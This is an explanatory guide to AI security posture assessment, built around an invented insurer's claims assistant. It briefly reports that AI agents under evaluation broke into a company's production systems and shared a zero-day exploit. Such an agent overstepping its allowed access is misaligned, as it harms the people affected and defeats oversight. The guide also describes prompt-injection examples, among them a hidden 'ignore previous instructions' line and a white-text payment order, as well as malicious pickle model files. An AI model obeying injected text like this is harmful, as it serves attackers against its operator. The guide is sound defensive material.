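# Assessing the security posture of AI systems: controls, vulnerability scanning, penetration testing, threat intelligence and scoring

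## What a security posture assessment of an AI system examines

A security posture assessment is a structured examination of how well a system, and the organisation running it, can prevent, detect and recover from attack at a given date. The practice comes from ordinary computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security posture* in terms of an organisation's people, hardware, software and policies, and its capacity "to react as the situation changes". An assessor therefore looks at staff and procedures as well as machines.

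The assessor of an AI system also has to examine a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI security from AI safety. Security protects AI systems against unauthorised use, tampering and attacks on their availability, while safety concerns whether those systems behave ethically, reliably and fairly. The two overlap in practice, since one attacker may get past a content filter and steal training data in the same operation. For both, a posture assessment starts by considering what an attacker might do.

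### An invented example: the claims assistant

Consider an insurer that runs a claims assistant. The insurer, the assistant and all the figures about them are invented.

A policyholder emails an insurer about a broken window. The insurer's software searches 40,000 claim files and fetches passages relevant to the email, a step called retrieval. It then combines the insurer's standing instructions, the email and the fetched passages into one text and sends it to a hosted model, meaning a model that an outside supplier runs on its own servers. If the model's answer contains a request to pay, the insurer's payment software transfers the money, up to 500 euros per payment. An AI model that can act through tools in this way is called an agent.

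### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities, controls and residual risk

An asset is anything whose loss, alteration or exposure would hurt the organisation. The 40,000 claim files and the money in the payment account are both assets. Scanning specialists use the word more narrowly. *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reserves it for things that can have vulnerabilities, such as a router, a laptop or a web application. An asset list the insurer made for a scanner may therefore include every server but omit the claim files.

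A threat is a possible source of harm to an asset, such as a fraudster who writes emails to trigger payments. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat succeed, for example when the payment software accepts any account number the model supplies.

A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes an attack harder, more visible or less harmful. For example, the insurer could make the payment software refuse any account that differs from the one in the policy record. The 500-euro limit is also a control. For each control, an assessor wants evidence, meaning a record that someone else can inspect, such as a configuration file, a log or a test result. A log entry showing a refused transfer is evidence that the account check exists, but a manager's assurance is not.

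NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the term as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". Even with the account check in place, a dishonest policyholder could persuade the assistant to pay an unfounded claim into the correct account. The limit applies to each payment but not to the total, so forty such payments would cost the insurer 20,000 euros.

### The parts of the system and what an attacker gains from each

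Reviews go wrong when reviewers treat "the AI" as a single component, according to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of a guide written by more than 170 security specialists and researchers. The guide recommends mapping how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, listing the parts at each step, and assigning each part an owner. A customer who rents a hosted model is still responsible for securing the application, the prompts, the retrieved data, the tool permissions and the monitoring, which make up most of the insurer's system.

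The model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and practise attacks on it without being noticed. Someone without access to them may still send the model many queries and train an imitation on the answers. Anyone who can alter the weights can change the behaviour of every product that uses them. The supplier holds the claims assistant's weights, so the insurer cannot protect them itself and has to ask the supplier for evidence that they are secure.

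System instructions are the text that the operator sends with each request. The insurer's instructions might set out which claims to pay at once and which to pass to staff. An attacker who reads them learns what to put in a false claim to get it paid, and if the attacker can also edit them, they can change how the assistant treats every claimant.

The retrieval store holds the claim files in searchable form. Software cuts each document into passages and saves each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The store is probably the most valuable part of the system to a thief, since claim files contain names, injuries and bank details. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that such stores rarely enforce the access permissions of the systems that supplied the documents, so a user may receive passages from a file they have no permission to open. Deleting a file does not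 automatically delete its passages. An attacker who obtains only the embeddings can try to reconstruct the text from them, and one who can add documents to the store can influence the answers that other people receive later.

Tools let the model take actions, and credentials are the passwords or keys the assistant uses to reach the mailbox, the claim files and the payment system. An attacker who steals a credential can bypass the model. The damage also depends on how much access the operator has granted. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that OWASP's 2026 Top 10 list of risks for language-model applications moved "excessive agency", which concerns the tools, credentials and scopes available to an agent, from sixth place to third.

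For data theft, the OWASP AI Exchange uses a test called the "lethal trifecta", which it credits to the programmer Simon Willison. The test has three conditions: an attacker's text reaches the model, the model can access sensitive data, and the system can send data out. The claims assistant meets the first two because it reads strangers' email and searches claim files. An assessor therefore has to look for any way the system could send data out, which can be as simple as the assistant displaying a link on a screen.

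Hosting software means the servers, libraries and web pages around the model. These have the same vulnerabilities as any other software, and a break-in may give access to the instructions, the store and the credentials together. The model's output adds another route of attack, because a script inside it can run in a reader's browser if a web page displays the output without sanitizing it.

The insurer needs logs to notice an attack and reconstruct it afterwards. But logs of the model's input contain copies of the emails and the claim passages, so an attacker who reads the logs obtains claim data without accessing the retrieval store. An attacker who can delete the logs can remove evidence of the attack.

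Suppliers provide the model, its hosting and often datasets and software libraries. A hosted model needs readable input, so claimants' data exists unencrypted outside the insurer's own systems, where an attacker who breaks into the supplier may find it. However, the OWASP AI Exchange points out that the supplier may protect its environment better than the customer could protect its own. The assessor asks where the model runs, what the supplier logs and how long it keeps the data.

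### Three differences from ordinary software

*Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.* SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in websites. Someone types a database command into a form field, and a badly built site executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the contents of the field separate from the command so that the database never executes them. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it.

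Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker puts text in the model's input that makes the model act against its operator's intentions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page or email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the NCSC published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the insurer's case, the fraudster needs only the insurer's email address, not a password. The fraudster could end an email with white text on a white background, stating that staff have approved the claim and that 500 euros should go out today.

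Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter out suspicious phrases. David C accepts that these techniques make prompt injection harder but argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Filters for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. On this view, there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. Research is active, and a better design could overturn that forecast. In an assessment today, prompt injection still belongs under residual risk, and the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The claims assistant's tools would let an attacker search 40,000 files and issue payments.

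David C favours constraining the tools with ordinary code, which behaves the same way each time. One rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the claims assistant from paying anyone while it handles a stranger's email. The insurer built the assistant to make such payments, so it has to decide how much risk to accept for the convenience.

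*The same input can give different outputs.* A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software around it usually draws at random from those probabilities. Suppose a malicious email has a 5 percent chance of triggering a payment each time it is sent. A tester who sends it once has a 95 percent chance of seeing a refusal and may record a pass, but a fraudster who sends it twenty times has about a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one payment, if the attempts are independent.

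Test results apply only to the configuration tested, however many tests are run. As the OWASP AI Exchange puts it, "Evaluation characterizes behaviour; it does not prove correctness." A new model version, a reworded instruction, another document source or an extra tool can invalidate earlier results. With a hosted model, the supplier may make such a change even if the insurer changes nothing. A usable test record therefore includes the model version, instructions, settings and date.

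Some model files can run code when someone loads them. Many use pickle, a Python storage format in which the file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one instruction imports the function that passes commands to the operating system, and a later one calls that function with a command the attacker chose. The command runs during loading, before the model has produced any output.

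*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites discoveries of malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public model collection, that steal credentials or open a remote connection for the attacker. The site hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Safer formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, restrict a file to data of a fixed structure.

Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 929 of them (9.3 percent), 9,544 models in total. Kellas and colleagues had found pickle in 44.9 percent of popular repositories in March 2025, but they included repositories of every age and identified pickle by file extension alone, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure a decline. They also observed that publishers who convert a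 model to Safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it, so an assessor should check which file the system actually loads. The insurer never loads the hosted model's file, but it may well run a small downloaded model to search its claim files, and the assessor should check which file is loaded for that model.

### Four activities and the questions they answer

A control review compares the system's protections with a list of those it should have, usually from a published catalogue. A vulnerability scan searches automatically for known kinds of weakness, and a penetration test is an authorised attack, within agreed limits, to learn what a real attacker could achieve. Threat intelligence is checked information about who attacks, what they want and how they work. According to NIST's *threat intelligence* entry, raw reports become intelligence once analysis has given them enough context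 to support a decision.

| Activity | Question it answers | For the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Control review | Is the protection there, and does it work? | Does the payment software refuse an account that differs from the policy record? |
| Vulnerability scanning | Are known weaknesses present? | Does any server run a library with a published flaw? |
| Penetration testing | What can an attacker achieve? | Can an outsider obtain a payment by email alone? |
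| Threat intelligence | What do attackers do? | Which methods do fraudsters use against insurers at present? |

None of these replaces another. A scanner could find every server fully up to date, and an attacker could still extract 500 euros with a single email, because the weakness is in how the insurer connected the model to the payment tool. The NCSC says scanning cannot match penetration testing in breadth or depth, but recommends scanning anyway because scanners run thousands of checks cheaply and leave testers free for problems that need a person. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, in the UK government's service manual, requires government services to do both and says teams should repeat them frequently as they build.

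A penetration test also has gaps. The testers have limited time and follow the routes that look promising, so a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not get in during that time. They may never discover that nobody at the insurer reads the payment log, which a control review would establish in an afternoon. The review can confirm that the account check is switched on but still miss a way around it. A score based on only one of these activities has the same gaps as that activity.

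Threat intelligence helps the assessor decide where to look, but it cannot show whether a particular system is weak. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a scheme in which UK financial regulators have combined threat intelligence with testing since 2014, using knowledge of real attackers to guide the assessment of a firm's defences.

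## Setting the scope and choosing the controls to check

Before anyone reviews a control or runs a scan, the organisation and its assessor agree in writing what the assessment covers. The scope statement lists the AI systems and their parts, names who is responsible for each part, describes the attackers and harms to consider, and gives a date and version. The choice of controls comes afterwards. In its steps for risk analysis, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), the foundation behind the AI Exchange, similarly puts arranging responsibility, and verifying the part that falls to outsiders, before selecting controls.

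### Listing the AI systems

An organisation needs to know which AI systems it has before it can assess them. According to OWASP's *General controls*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, the aim of an AI programme is to "make sure that all AI initiatives are known and under control". The chapter recommends extending existing records, such as the inventory of services in use, so the insurer can start from its software list and add what is missing.

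The most common omission from the scope is shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff adopt without approval. Invoices and expense claims show paid subscriptions, sign-in records show which outside services staff use with their work accounts, and network logs show connections to AI suppliers. A free chatbot on a personal phone won't appear in any of these records, so the assessor also has to ask staff, who will answer honestly only if they don't expect to be punished.

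Suppose the insurer expected to list one system and found six. Besides the claims assistant, it has an email program with a button that summarises messages and a search assistant that answers questions about the staff handbook. A claims manager has built a workflow that assigns new claims to adjusters, the programmers use a coding agent, and several adjusters paste claimants' letters into a free chatbot.

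For each system, the inventory records an owner, a purpose, the data it can read, the actions it can take and whether it receives text from outsiders. The insurer can use these entries to decide what to assess first. The claims assistant is the obvious choice because it reads strangers' email and pays out money. The other five stay on the list, each with a reason for leaving it out of this assessment. The chatbot, though, needs attention before the next assessment because claimants' medical details are already going to a company with which the insurer has no contract.

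### The AI bill of materials and who is responsible for each part

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, software and services that make up one AI system. BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems* describes a free OWASP tool that generates one for a model. The tool lists the model's components, data sources and dependencies in CycloneDX, a standard format that other software can read. This list covers only the model, so the insurer still has to add the parts it built around the model, where a fraudster is most likely to succeed.

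The list becomes more useful when each entry also names a responsible party and the evidence to request. For the claims assistant it might look like this:

| Part | What the entry records | Who is responsible | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Supplier, exact version, hosting location | Supplier | Independent audit report, notices of version changes |
| Standing instructions | Revision number, date, author | Claims department | Change history |
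| Downloaded search model | Source, file format, checksum | IT department | The file itself |
| Retrieval store | Origin of the 40,000 files, access rules | IT department | Access settings, deletion log |
| Payment software | Version, 500-euro limit, account check | Finance department | Configuration, log of a refused transfer |
| Credentials | Account, rights, expiry date | IT department | Export of the account's rights |
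| Logs | Contents, location, retention period | Insurer and supplier | Retention settings on both sides |

A checksum is a short code that software computes from a file. If someone alters the file, the code no longer matches.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides responsibility by role. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) defines a customer as an organisation that consumes AI services and is responsible for its own internal controls. The companion *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) defines an application provider as one that builds applications for end users on top of models and is responsible for its own infrastructure and products. The insurer has both roles because it rents a model and has built an application on it that policyholders use. If it describes itself only as a customer, it will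 overlook its duties as an application provider.

The customer guidelines also recommend defining who implements a control and who validates it, as these can be different parties. For example, the supplier encrypts the emails it stores, and the insurer validates this by reading the supplier's audit report.

Entries with two responsible parties need the most care. Suppose the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, and the insurer stores none of its own because it thinks the supplier keeps them for a year. If the insurer discovers a fraud 45 days after it happened, nobody can reconstruct what the model received. The assessor can find this gap by comparing the two companies' retention settings.

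### Attackers, harms, date and version

The scope statement describes attackers by what they have at the start. For the claims assistant, the insurer might include an outsider with only an email address, a policyholder with a real policy, an employee with ordinary access to claim files, and someone who has stolen one of the assistant's credentials. It might exclude a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the model supplier, because the insurer could do little about it. The statement should include this exclusion so that readers can disagree with it.

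Each harm needs a threshold that two people would apply in the same way. "The assistant discloses any part of one claimant's file to another person" and "the assistant pays any amount that the insurer's rules do not allow" are clear enough, but people could disagree after the test about what counts as "serious data loss". The insurer would probably also include an attacker changing the outcome of someone else's claim or making the assistant unavailable for more than four hours. It also needs to decide whether to count errors that no attacker caused. If the assistant misreads a genuine invoice and overpays, the insurer loses money but nobody has attacked it, so the case belongs in a quality review.

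Test results apply only to the configuration tested, so the statement specifies the production system on a given day, including the model version, instruction revision, connected tools and payment limit. If the model is hosted, the insurer should ask the supplier to keep the version unchanged during the assessment, or at least to announce any change.

The statement should also specify when the assessment expires. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Its examples of triggers include new model deployments, regulatory updates and security incidents. "Significant" is open to interpretation, so the insurer might list its own triggers, such as a new tool, a new source of documents or a higher payment limit. Otherwise the team that wants to raise the limit to 2,000 euros will decide whether that change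 is significant.

### OWASP's grid of deployment and governance

The scope also depends on how much freedom an agent has and how closely the organisation supervises it. OWASP published a model for comparing the two on 3 June 2026, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model. As Poireault (2026), in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*, describes it, an organisation takes one agent workflow at a time and places it first on an axis of six deployment types. The insurer's six systems happen to cover them all:

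| Type | Meaning | The insurer's example |
|---|---|---|
| AT0, shadow AI | Staff adopt tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval | The free chatbot |
| AT1, vendor-embedded assistant | The vendor controls the tool and the organisation only uses it | The email summary button |
| AT2, platform integrated | An AI platform works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code | The handbook search |
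| AT3, citizen-developer agent | Staff configure the agent without writing code, and it acts on real data | The claims manager's workflow |
| AT4, code-executing agent | The agent writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges | The programmers' coding agent |
| AT5, custom in-house agent | The organisation built the agent and controls its identity, tools and boundaries | The claims assistant |

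The organisation then grades its governance of that workflow on four levels:

- **Level 0, unaware and ad hoc.** The organisation has no policies or bill of materials for its agents, keeps few logs and handles incidents as ordinary IT faults.
- **Level 1, experimentation without guardrails.** General AI policies exist and someone occasionally attacks the system as a test. Nobody has defined how far an agent may act alone or when it must hand over to a person, and accountability is diffuse.
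- **Level 2, policy-defined, human-in-the-loop.** Formal policies tie each use to the relevant regulations, and a person must take part in high-impact decisions. The agent has a named owner, logs, version records and a bill of materials, but monitoring is only periodic.
- **Level 3, integrated, continuous oversight.** Staff follow the agents' behaviour on live dashboards and can halt them with a kill switch, and software enforces the organisation's policies automatically.

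A coloured table combines the two gradings. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the OWASP report, presented green cells for workflows whose governance matches their deployment, yellow cells for those where security and governance teams may lack full oversight, and red cells for those where deployment has outpaced governance. Fogel advised against operating in the red cells.

The claims assistant is AT5 even though another company supplies its model. The insurer wrote the instructions, connected the payment software and chose the credentials, so it controls the identity, tools and boundaries that define this type. The assistant resembles an AT2 system in that it works with the insurer's data and can't run arbitrary code, but an AT2 system runs on a platform that someone else designed. Here, the insurer's own staff decided that an email could lead to a payment.

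The assistant's governance level is harder to settle. Suppose the insurer has a general AI policy and keeps logs, but nobody owned the assistant or had drawn up its bill of materials before the assessment began. The 500-euro limit is a defined limit on autonomy, which is more than Level 1 describes, but Level 2 requires a person in high-impact decisions, and the assistant pays without one. The insurer could reasonably argue that 500 euros is not a high-impact decision if it also capped the total, but it doesn't, so Level 1 is the fairer grade. The organisation carries the most responsibility for this type of agent, so the second-lowest level of governance is clearly a mismatch.

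One of the two remedies OWASP offers is to add controls built for agents, such as live records of normal behaviour, mechanisms that immediately contain or stop an agent, and credentials that expire quickly. The insurer could cap total payments per hour, have the software suspend the assistant when it reaches the cap, and issue a separate credential for each claim, all of which takes time to build.

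The other remedy is to reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough. The insurer could do this immediately by letting the assistant prepare payments and having staff approve them. If the assistant handles 120 payments a day and each approval takes three minutes, approvals take six hours of staff time a day. If 90 of those payments are under 100 euros and staff approve only the other 30, approvals take an hour and a half. The small payments would then still need a cap on their total. A sensible plan would begin with staff approval and relax it as the new controls prove effective.

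The grid has limits as a scoping tool. AT0 describes a lack of approval and could apply to any software, so an unapproved coding agent would sit in the same row as an unapproved chatbot. AT5 would cover both an in-house agent that only reads the staff handbook and one that moves money. The grid also doesn't record who checked the claimed governance level. The security practitioner Saleme objects in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* that an organisation that graded itself can occupy the same cell as one that passed an independent attack test. An assessor can use the insurer's own placing to choose where to look, but shouldn't report it as a finding.

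### The control catalogues

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is the most complete AI-specific catalogue among the published ones that control reviews rely on. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with assessment, audit and mapping materials, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The role-specific guidelines are additional to these. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a review of version 1.0, notes that each control is labelled by type, ownership, place in the architecture, lifecycle stage and the threats it addresses. An assessor can filter by these labels before reading any control in full.

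NIST has a much older general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, which many organisations already apply to their ordinary systems. NIST is now preparing overlays for AI. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to one kind of technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that this involves selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. "COSAiS" stood for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents from before the change keep their old titles, so anyone searching for the project's documents needs both names.

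None of the overlays is final. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline for five reports: an overview, followed by overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. NIST planned to publish the first two as public drafts by the third quarter of the US fiscal year, which ended in June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. As of its October update, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline.

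That outline covers predictive AI and uses two examples, machine maintenance and the screening of job applicants. The insurer needs the overlays for generative AI and single agents, which are due later. Until they appear, an assessor who works with NIST's controls has to adapt SP 800-53 by hand, and can use the outline's method as a guide. NIST starts from a list of known attacks on AI, maps each attack to controls, sets aside the controls that the organisation should already have, and tailors the rest. Each finished entry would then name the attack it counters, so an assessor could drop any control whose attack cannot happen to the system being assessed.

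An assessor should check the assumption behind setting controls aside. NIST assumes that a security failure would do moderate harm, the middle of three federal grades, and that the organisation already has the standard set of SP 800-53 controls for that grade in place. It has asked for comments on this assumption and may revise it. An insurer without those controls could satisfy an overlay and still lack basic protections. An insurer that holds 40,000 files with medical details might also rate the harm as high.

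NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to organisations that adopt AI. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the profile as a nonbinding "Initial Preliminary Draft" on which NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. The article suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could nevertheless treat it as a benchmark for diligence. That would be a reason for the insurer's lawyers to read it, but a preliminary draft is a poor basis for a pass or fail judgement.

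In 2025 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released SAFE-AI, which links attack techniques to existing SP 800-53 controls. The techniques come from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. SAFE-AI suits an assessor whose client already uses SP 800-53 and can't wait for the overlays.

OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026) is closer to a handbook, explaining AI attacks in more detail than a list of controls can. The April 2026 copy is 321 pages long. OWASP says the contents feed into ISO standards and the EU's AI Act. It also describes them as "constantly-evolving", so an assessor who cites the text has to record the date of the copy.

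The formal standards bodies have published final standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 27001 does the same for information security. Both cover the management system, meaning policies, roles and reviews, so an organisation can meet them and still have an assistant that pays fraudsters. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is more technical and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to disposal.

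| Catalogue | Main readers | How far an assessor can test the wording | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Providers and customers, by role | Some deadlines are exact, but many controls require only a maintained policy | Published |
| NIST overlays | Organisations that already use SP 800-53 | Good once the organisation fills in the open values | Concept paper and one outline |
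| Cyber AI Profile | Organisations adopting AI | Describes outcomes, so the assessor must devise the tests | Preliminary draft |
| SAFE-AI | Assessors who use SP 800-53 | Follows the wording of SP 800-53 | Published |
| AI Exchange | Developers and security staff | Explains well, with few pass marks | Published, always changing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 27001 | Management | Good for procedures, weak for a system's behaviour | Published |
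| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators | Separates mandatory from recommended measures | Published |

The AI Controls Matrix is the best main catalogue for the insurer because it is complete and has guidance for both of its roles. The AI Exchange can supplement it on prompt injection. To find gaps between the two, the assessor could use OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), a free tool that maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. The assessor picks a vulnerability that matters to the claims assistant and looks up which controls each framework lists for it.

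### How the wording changes the check

Nearly every catalogue requires limits on what a system may do. In the January outline, NIST tailors AC-06, Least Privilege, so that the organisation authorises "the minimum set of access rights for users, services, models, and pipelines" to perform their functions. The text is for predictive AI, but the principle also applies to the claims assistant. An assessor would export each account's rights and compare them with the assistant's job. The assistant fails if it can delete claim files, because its job does not require that, but its right to make payments passes because its function is to pay claims.

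The OWASP AI Exchange starts from the organisation's decisions. Its *General controls* calls for boundaries that include "prohibited autonomous actions", which should be "documented in governance and reflected in technical policy". The assessor looks for a document that lists what the assistant may never do alone, then for the code that enforces the list. The same right to make payments now fails, because nobody at the insurer recorded a decision that the assistant may pay without a person. An assessor who used only the NIST wording would never have raised this question, while one who used only the OWASP wording might have missed the right to delete files, unless someone had prohibited it.

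An organisation's role can change a check even within one catalogue. Control A&A-02 of the AI Controls Matrix has the same wording for every role: "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." In its guidelines for customers, the Cloud Security Alliance interprets this as "Review independent assessments conducted by the provider", so the insurer passes if it has obtained the model supplier's audit report and looked for gaps. The guidelines for application providers require them to "Engage qualified independent assessors with AI expertise", with attack testing where it applies. If the insurer is assessed as an application provider, the supplier's report is not enough, because it doesn't cover the insurer's payment software.

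Catalogues also divide the same requirements into different numbers of controls. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* maps an earlier version of the matrix to SP 800-53 and matches NIST's account management control, AC-02, to eleven controls in the matrix. If the insurer manages its accounts badly, it could fail one control in SP 800-53 and up to eleven in the matrix. A count of failed controls therefore means little without the name and version of the catalogue.

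### Common mistakes in scoping

Assessors often leave out supplier systems because the insurer can't inspect them. The Cloud Security Alliance's customer guidelines cover the whole supply chain, including an AI provider's subcontractors. The insurer can ask whether the supplier's audit report covers the service the insurer rents, which subcontractors handle claimants' data, and whether the supplier has fixed the report's critical findings. If the supplier refuses to answer, the assessor records the refusal as a gap.

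Test environments are easy to forget because they serve no customers. But a developer may have copied all 40,000 claim files and a working payment credential into one, and an attacker would gain as much there as in production. Tests of capable agents can also cause harm outside the test. Cross (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* that agents OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. The agents found and shared a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and no human attacker took part. The claims assistant is far less capable of this, but the programmers' coding agent might not be. The scope should therefore include every environment that holds real data or credentials, or from which an agent can reach other systems.

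Two teams tend to overlook agent credentials. The people who manage staff accounts may not count an agent as a user, while those who built the agent treat its password as a technical setting. Cross also cites the company Obsidian Security's finding that traditional security tools routinely miss cases in which an agent gains more access than it should have. Obsidian sells security products and has an interest in that conclusion, but an assessor can check it with little effort by comparing the credentials in the bill of materials with the accounts that the insurer's access reviews cover. If the reviews omit the mailbox and payment accounts, nobody is checking what those accounts can access.

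The opposite mistake is to apply a whole catalogue to a system that needs a third of it. NIST advises organisations to borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" from its overlays. Its January list of candidate controls includes automatic voltage controls for power equipment, which make sense for a company that runs a model on its own machines. But the insurer rents its model and has no such equipment to inspect.

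Suppose that 82 of the 247 objectives in the AI Controls Matrix apply to the claims assistant, and the insurer meets 60 of those 82, or 73 percent. If the assessor keeps all 247 and marks the other 165 as met because nothing is wrong with them, the score rises to 91 percent. If the assessor marks them as not met because the insurer has no evidence for them, the score falls to 24 percent. The insurer's security is the same in all three cases. At an hour per objective, keeping all 247 would also add 165 hours of work on controls that could not affect the assistant.

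An insurer that wants a good result has an incentive to exclude too much, so each exclusion needs a written reason approved by someone outside the project. It is reasonable to exclude a control because the supplier operates it, provided that the supplier has an audit report covering it. Writing "not relevant" is not enough, particularly when the control concerns payments.

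## Using threat intelligence to decide what to test

The insurer's scope statement names four kinds of attacker and four harms. That makes sixteen combinations, most of which can happen in several ways, and the assessor can't try them all in a few weeks. Knowing what attackers have done to similar systems helps the assessor decide which routes to test in depth now and which to leave for next year.

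### The intelligence cycle

Analysts work in a cycle. They ask a question, collect reports, check them, use the result, and later review whether it helped.

The answer to the question should change a decision. The insurer could ask how outsiders have used messages alone in the past year to make an assistant pay money or disclose another person's data. This question follows from the scope statement and helps the assessor decide which reports to collect and which to skip. A question such as "What are the threats to AI?" is too broad to guide anyone.

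Checking a threat report means asking who saw the event, how they know what happened, and what they gain by publishing it. It also means tracing the report to its original source. For example, ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* is a national response team's account of findings Google had published, so an assessor who files both reports has only one observation.

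Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, describes defenders who read their adversaries' playbooks and organise their defence around them. An assessor uses a threat report by adding a test, a log or a control, or by recording a decision to do nothing. At the review, the assessor checks whether the report still holds and whether the test found anything. If no tests have changed after a year of reading reports, the insurer is asking the wrong question or reading the wrong sources.

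### Indicators expire, behaviour lasts

An indicator is a trace of a particular attack, such as the sender's email address, an internet address or the checksum of a malicious file. Software can block indicators automatically, so it is worth loading them into a filter the day they arrive. But an attacker can open a new mailbox or alter a file in minutes, and the old indicator will no longer match.

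Descriptions of behaviour, which security staff call tactics, techniques and procedures, cover what attackers want and how they try to get it. In *Cyber threat intelligence*, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense says they have "revolutionized detection and response". The center isn't a neutral judge, because MITRE publishes the best-known catalogues of such behaviour. But the reasoning is sound, because an attacker who has to abandon a method must learn another, which takes far longer than changing an address.

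In prompt injection, the exact wording of the malicious text is an indicator, and the behaviour is hiding an instruction in a document that the model will read. If the assessor copies one published phrase into a test email and the assistant ignores it, the insurer learns only that the assistant ignored that phrase. To test the behaviour, the assessor would use several wordings, in more than one language, and place them in attachments as well as in the email itself.

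### What each source can see

| Source | What its authors can see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model companies' threat reports | Accounts and prompts on their own services | Attacks that use downloaded models, and what a customer's tools did afterwards |
| Security companies' threat reports | Their customers' email, devices and sign-ins | Organisations that aren't customers |
| Government advisories | Reports from victims and from intelligence services | Recent events, since advisories often appear late |
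| Vulnerability catalogues | Flaws in named products | Mistakes in how one organisation connected its products |
| Decoy servers | Anyone who scans the internet indiscriminately | Attackers who choose their target first |
| Incident databases | Cases that somebody made public | Cases that victims kept quiet or never noticed |
| Sharing bodies | Members' private cases | Everyone else's cases |

Reports from model companies cover both attackers who use AI and attackers who target it, and an assessor should separate the two. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is mostly about attackers who use AI. It reports that in the last quarter of 2025, attackers increasingly used AI for reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on the misuse of their models. Such findings suggest that a convincing email is more likely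 to trick one of the insurer's employees into giving up a password, so they support testing what an attacker could do with a stolen credential. They contain little information about attacks on the claims assistant itself.

Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) says the company had not seen advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient groups that often work for states) directly attack frontier models or generative AI products. But it had seen private companies frequently try to copy models through mass querying, which Google calls model extraction. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* describes one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Google's Gemini model reveal its reasoning.

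That number is smaller than it sounds, because fifty employees who each send 100 prompts a day would send 100,000 in twenty working days. Google, which treats the copying as theft of its intellectual property, relied on its own judgment of the cluster's pattern to classify it as extraction. The claims assistant runs on a supplier's model, so the finding is a reason to ask the supplier how it detects mass querying, not to run a test. However, a fraud ring could adapt the method to learn the insurer's payment rules by submitting 200 small claims that each differ in one detail. The insurer would notice only if somebody compared claims across policyholders.

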